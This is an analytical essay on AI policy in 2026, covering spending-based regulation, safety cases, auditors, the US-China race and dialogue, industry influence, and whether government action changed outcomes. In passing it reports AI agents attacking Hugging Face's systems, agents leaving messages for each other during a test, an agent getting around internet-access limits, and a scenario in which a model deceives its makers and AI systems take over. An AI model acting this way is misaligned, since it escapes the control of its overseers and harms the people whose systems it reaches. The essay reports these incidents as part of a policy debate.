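Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than models, to avoid most arguments about thresholds. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI, which would exempt most start-ups. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, and legislators without technical training can understand it.

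The rules could then cover everything risky the company does, including how it protects secret training methods and screens employees. They would have covered OpenAI's research prototype, which led the attack on Hugging Face, regardless of how much computing power it took to train or whether OpenAI planned to release it. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

A company might split itself into smaller firms to stay under the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers. They have no good answer to the other main objection, which is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the limit. They expect society would then have to invest heavily in protecting infrastructure. A spending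 rule would also do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model weights abroad.

### Safety cases and outside auditors

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator writes it, and a regulator or an independent expert looks for flaws. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 people died. The method suits a fast-changing technology because the regulator doesn't have to list every danger in advance. The developer, who knows the system best, has to show that it has found the dangers and dealt with them.

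A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that its long flying record meant it was safe. AI developers face a more basic problem because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can yet give strong numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. An honest safety case for a frontier model would therefore have large gaps, and a regulator would have to decide how large a gap to accept.

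Outside auditors can check the argument, but under the White House accord each company hires its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A regulator could assign the auditors or license them, as the FRONTIER Act would do for the largest developers' verification organisations. There may also be too few qualified auditors, since the developers compete to hire the same experts.

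### When early rules do harm

Supporters of waiting have a good case. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* warns that regulators who hurry may waste their effort on a technology that fizzles out, or write rules that are too strict or too weak. The 10^26 threshold, for example, was a guess, and if Congress had made it the only trigger for AI regulation in 2023, lawmakers might now be struggling to change it.

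Early rules can also burden people who have little to do with the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill on AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring, which was under consideration until March 2025. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad. A large company can give that work to its lawyers, but a small one may avoid using AI instead.

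Rules may also address the wrong risks. The reports that Biden's order required would probably not have revealed agents leaving messages for each other during a test. Koonin (2026), a Hoover Institution paper, adds that frontier AI is much harder to regulate than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, because compliance is difficult to verify.

These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe a design, forbid a line of research or delay every release. They are weaker against a duty to report when an agent gets around its controls, because that duty leaves developers free to build what they like. Lawmakers should still expect to get details wrong, so they could start with a short form and a few companies, and expand the duty if the reports prove useful.

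### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will probably change society about as gradually as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They reason that hospitals, banks and factories take years to reorganise their work around a new ability, even if it appears suddenly in a laboratory, so society has time to notice problems and adapt.

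They therefore conclude that governments should make society resilient enough to absorb failures and attacks, and should reduce uncertainty about what AI is doing. They oppose drastic controls based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave defenders with fewer tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of the same argument, Narayanan recommends promoting the spread of AI as well as resilience, and judges that preparation for catastrophic risks is incomplete but "on track".

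The events of 2026 support much of this. Hugging Face showed resilience by detecting OpenAI's agents and stopping them within days. It relied on GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, so access to an open-weight model helped a defender. The June export controls cut off every user's access to two models, and there is no public evidence that this prevented any harm.

But the same attack weakens the argument that slow adoption leaves time to respond. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a model that its own developer is running. OpenAI's prototype had no customers, yet its agents reached another company's systems. The median of 43 days to fix known software flaws suggests that defenders can also be slower than the argument requires. Some dangers can therefore arrive before a technology spreads, though this does not prove that AI will transform society quickly, since a test that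 goes wrong is a fairly ordinary industrial accident.

Resilience also depends on information, because a hospital can't prepare for a kind of attack that a developer has seen but not disclosed. If reducing uncertainty is as important as Narayanan and Kapoor think, their view supports a legal duty to report incidents, even though they oppose stronger controls. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, similarly says that their argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI is already causing.

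## Whether governments have the will and the leverage to act

A duty to report incidents would give officials information, but many people doubt that officials would act on it. They argue that restraint would put the US at too great a disadvantage against China, that companies hold the models and the expertise, and that industry shapes policy. They also argue that politicians wait for visible harm, and that AI could improve too quickly for anyone to step in. Events in 2026 allow a partial test of these arguments.

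### The race with China

The administration itself makes the argument about China most often. In an interview after the midterm elections, Trump said of AI, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," and added that China "has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China", as Roll Call reported. Trump has also said that winning would help address the technology's risks, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

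The argument can be written as a comparison. Suppose racing gives a country an advantage worth V, but adds q to the chance of a disaster that would cost it L. Racing then pays if:

V > q × L

If the advantage is worth 100 units and the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, racing is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of disaster by less than 10 percentage points. Trump has called the idea of an AI catastrophe a hoax, so he presumably thinks racing adds almost no risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears a Chinese lead as much as Trump does but thinks the added risk is large enough to justify slowing down. Much of the dispute about China is therefore about how dangerous AI is. China's choices still matter, because if it races anyway, American restraint removes only the American part of the danger.

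China does have guardrails on AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public generative AI services and pass a security assessment. Those rules mostly concern political content, so they don't show that Chinese developers take catastrophic risks seriously.

The administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with its fear of losing to China. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Still, if the administration can accept the risk of selling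 China these chips, it could probably accept a two-week delay to an American model.

### The dialogue with Beijing

Rivals can compete and still want to avoid accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building nuclear weapons. A runaway AI agent could damage either rival's banks, and a government that mistook the damage for an enemy attack might retaliate.

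American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House a few days later to a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

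After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge about nuclear weapons in 2024.

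So far this is a modest result. Bessent described the military agreement in a television interview, and neither account explains what counts as a major action or how one side could check on the other. There is no public record of anyone using the alert channel. Washington also can't warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard of, and even OpenAI didn't learn until 20 July what its agents had been doing since May.

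The dialogue doesn't aim to slow AI down. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Amodei has written that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, but he would also keep restricting its access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). His two aims are in tension, because chip controls protect the lead that would give American companies time to be careful but also make China less willing to cooperate. Chips remained in dispute after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the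 two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### What companies know and what the government controls

Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that AI is moving fast and most institutions, including governments, can't keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Companies have the models, the logs and most of the people who understand them, while the government's testing centre is small.

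The government can influence AI companies without knowing as much as they do. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most of the American ones rely heavily on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. To slow the training of new models, officials would need to influence perhaps a dozen companies. Controlling chips would work slowly, though, because those already in data centres would keep running, and it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

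The government is also a customer, but its spending gives it limited leverage. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, $200 million is 0.4 per cent of that total. Anthropic chose to risk its government business rather than loosen its terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

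Companies depend on the government more in other ways. They need permits for data centres and licences to sell some products abroad, and they want help against foreign spies. Companies that want to slow down together would also need the government's help, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law. Congress could exempt them, but one administration's promise not to enforce the law would not bind the next.

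Officials can also learn about flaws in a company's models from its competitors. The June controls on Anthropic's models followed warnings from Amazon and other companies, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government therefore doesn't have to find every flaw itself, but it needs enough experts to tell a serious warning from a minor one, particularly when the company giving the warning sells a rival product.

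### How far industry shapes policy

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

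Critics on the right share some of this suspicion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that rules written for today's leading AI companies would crush new ones that can't afford to comply. It also questions how independent the evaluators are. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that METR gets some from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. These ties are a good reason for somebody other than the company to choose its evaluators, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

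Companies seem to have the most influence over government where the subject is technical and few voters are paying attention. The administration let the companies settle the details of the safety accord among themselves, and its chip policy changed after a chip company lobbied for months. But the industry doesn't always get what it wants. In September 2026, some of the leading companies asked for binding rules, and the White House refused.

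### Policy windows and focusing events

Officials who ignore warnings may still act after a disaster. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three streams that usually run separately: problems people notice, proposals experts have prepared, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it may soon close. While it is open, people with a finished proposal can get a law passed that had no chance a month before.

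Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, such as oil spills and earthquakes, in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or shows that such harm is possible. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials can't keep it quiet while they decide what to do.

By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face was a weak focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, but few people suffered visible harm, and the story came out in pieces between 16 July and 26 August. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew more attention. He warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and his post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it about a week later in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

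In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were in place by mid-September, but the political conditions were not. Lawmakers had bills ready on kill switches, testing and incident reports, and Solender reported that the warnings had revived them. But Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess, and Trump dismissed the danger. After the Democrats' victory in November, Trump said he didn't "mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats, though he would not accept "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). His speech in Shenzhen less than two weeks later suggests that his position has changed only a little.

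Solender observes that the parties now work together mainly in crises. His examples, all from the Congress that began in January 2021, are a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and a gun safety law. Only the gun law was a quick response to shocking events, the mass shootings of May 2022. Lawmakers had wanted for years to spend more on infrastructure, and political conditions then allowed it.

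A crisis also favours whichever proposal is already written, which may not be the best one. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many members had little time to read it. An AI law written that quickly could give officials sweeping powers with weak limits.

Officials can act before there is visible harm. In June 2026, they restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI before anyone had publicly reported an attack using either company's models. They could do this because the Commerce Department already had the legal power and OpenAI agreed to a request. Congress is more likely to need a crisis before it acts, because it has to assemble a majority for anything new.

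### Two scenarios of a rapid jump

If AI systems take over much of AI research, their abilities could jump within months. In September Amodei predicted that, unless researchers slow down, AI agents working as a swarm might be capable of seizing control of the internet six to 12 months later, between March and September 2027. On that timeline, a law that took a year to pass would come too late.

Two well-known scenarios disagree about what the US government would do. In one, *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast that officials would grasp the stakes by about 2026 or 2027 and start a state-led project like the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the best researchers to move to a secure site and the companies to more or less agree to take part.

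*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, depicts officials who are briefed by a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, but know far less than it does about its models. They join a committee that oversees the company only after a whistleblower reveals, in October 2027, that the newest model may be deceiving its makers. China has already stolen an earlier model, so the committee is afraid to slow down. In one ending it carries on and the AI systems kill nearly everyone, while in the other it slows down and people keep control, although very few of them hold the power.

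| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs frontier development | A state-led project by 2027 or 2028 | A private company, with officials overseeing it from October 2027 | Private companies |
| How officials learn of danger | They see rapid progress and foreign spying | Company briefings, then a leak | Companies, a victim, outside researchers and a former employee |
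| How much AI speeds up AI progress | About 10 times | 1.5 times in early 2026, 3 times in January 2027, 50 times by September 2027 | 1.9 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
| Relations with China | A race the US has to win | A race in which China steals a model | A race with an alert channel |

Events so far look more like *AI 2027* than Aschenbrenner's scenario, because private companies are still in charge and officials have usually learned of accidents after the fact. But the public warnings in 2026 came from several sources and earlier than in *AI 2027*, while people could still stop the systems involved. There is no state-led project, though the date Aschenbrenner gave for one hasn't arrived. The figures for speed aren't strictly comparable, because METR measured growth in a capability index while both scenarios describe the pace of research. Matching early events also doesn't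 show that a scenario's ending is right.

The argument that government can't react depends heavily on how much AI progress speeds up. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI would advance as much during a 12-month legislative process as it used to in about 23 months. That would be uncomfortable, but a legislature could cope by leaving the details to an agency. At 50 times, one year would bring 50 years of progress at the old pace, and no government could write a law in time. Officials who think such a jump is possible have to put their powers and plans in place before they know whether it will happen.

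### What happened when the companies slowed down

In 2026 several companies held back their own models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Later that month Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to the Wall Street Journal. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

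No public evidence shows that an agency ordered any of these steps. In each case, the company appears to have acted on problems that it or others had found in its models. Government pressure may have contributed, since by mid-September OpenAI faced investigations by a senator and the FTC and was considering a stock market listing. But nobody has produced evidence that a pause would have been shorter without that pressure.

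The companies and their staff also asked for public rules. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Three days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He thought regulating all American frontier companies would work best, because it would bind those that refused to slow down voluntarily. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and more than 1,100 AI employees called for tools to slow development.

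President Trump resisted the push for AI regulation. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy", and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported his view that the country needs only a smart president. He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". That overstates the government's power, because no existing law clearly lets officials halt a dangerous model that runs only inside an American company.

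Washington then moved partway toward what the companies had proposed. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed the accord, which provides for outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei had already offered to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic, and Altman had promised to match him. The accord extended a similar idea to more companies but included no request that any of them slow down. The government initiated the talks with China itself, and AI was on the agenda before the companies' proposals could have had much effect.

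### Did policy change any outcome?

A policy affects an outcome if it changes a model's release date, its safeguards, its developer's security or the amount of harm the model does. A meeting or a signed document doesn't count by itself. In the table, "shown" means someone involved has confirmed the change and its link to the government. "Plausible" means the policy could well have made a difference, but the same thing might have happened anyway. "Unsupported" means there is no public evidence for the claim.

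| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June | Shown |
| The same controls led to a stronger safeguard on Fable 5 | Shown |
| A White House request delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 | Shown |
| Anthropic's June promises gave officials better early access to its later models | Plausible |
| The accord led companies to hire outside auditors | Plausible |
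| CISA's June directive made federal networks harder to attack | Plausible |
| The review of GPT-6 Astra made it safer | Plausible |
| The June controls prevented an attack | Unsupported |
| Government pressure caused the company pauses | Unsupported |
| The talks with Beijing have reduced the danger from AI | Unsupported |
| The June restrictions cost the United States its lead over China | Unsupported |

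Fable 5 is the clearest case, but it also shows how little a confirmed effect can prove. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic trained it while working closely with the government. In more than 99 per cent of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon reported, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

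Anthropic disputes that there was much danger to remove. Amazon's researchers had used the technique to find several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated that last step, every model it tested could produce such code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The company has an obvious interest in this result, and Commerce hasn't published its own evidence. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, the controls may have been meant partly to make Anthropic react faster to the next warning, and nobody can measure yet whether it will.

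GPT-5.6 was the first model that the government asked an American company to restrict before launch, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company began with a limited preview at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers needed government clearance to use the model. OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, but it evidently wanted to give more people access sooner. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration approved the wide release, though the White House denies this. No public evidence shows that the 13-day delay led to a new safeguard or prevented any harm.

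The plausible cases are harder to judge because the companies were already moving in the same direction. In June, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work with them, and computing power for their research. But it had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, and it describes the promises as partly a continuation of that work. It is also too early to tell whether CISA's directive has reduced attacks.

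The three confirmed effects all date from one month. In each case, officials used a power they already had or made a request that the company accepted, and the company wanted to sell the model. None involved a model used only inside a company, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. No one has confirmed that the policies reduced harm, but this is weak evidence against them, since a prevented attack leaves no record. Officials could make the next case easier to judge by publishing, once it is safe, the flaw they found, the fix they asked for and the company's planned release date.
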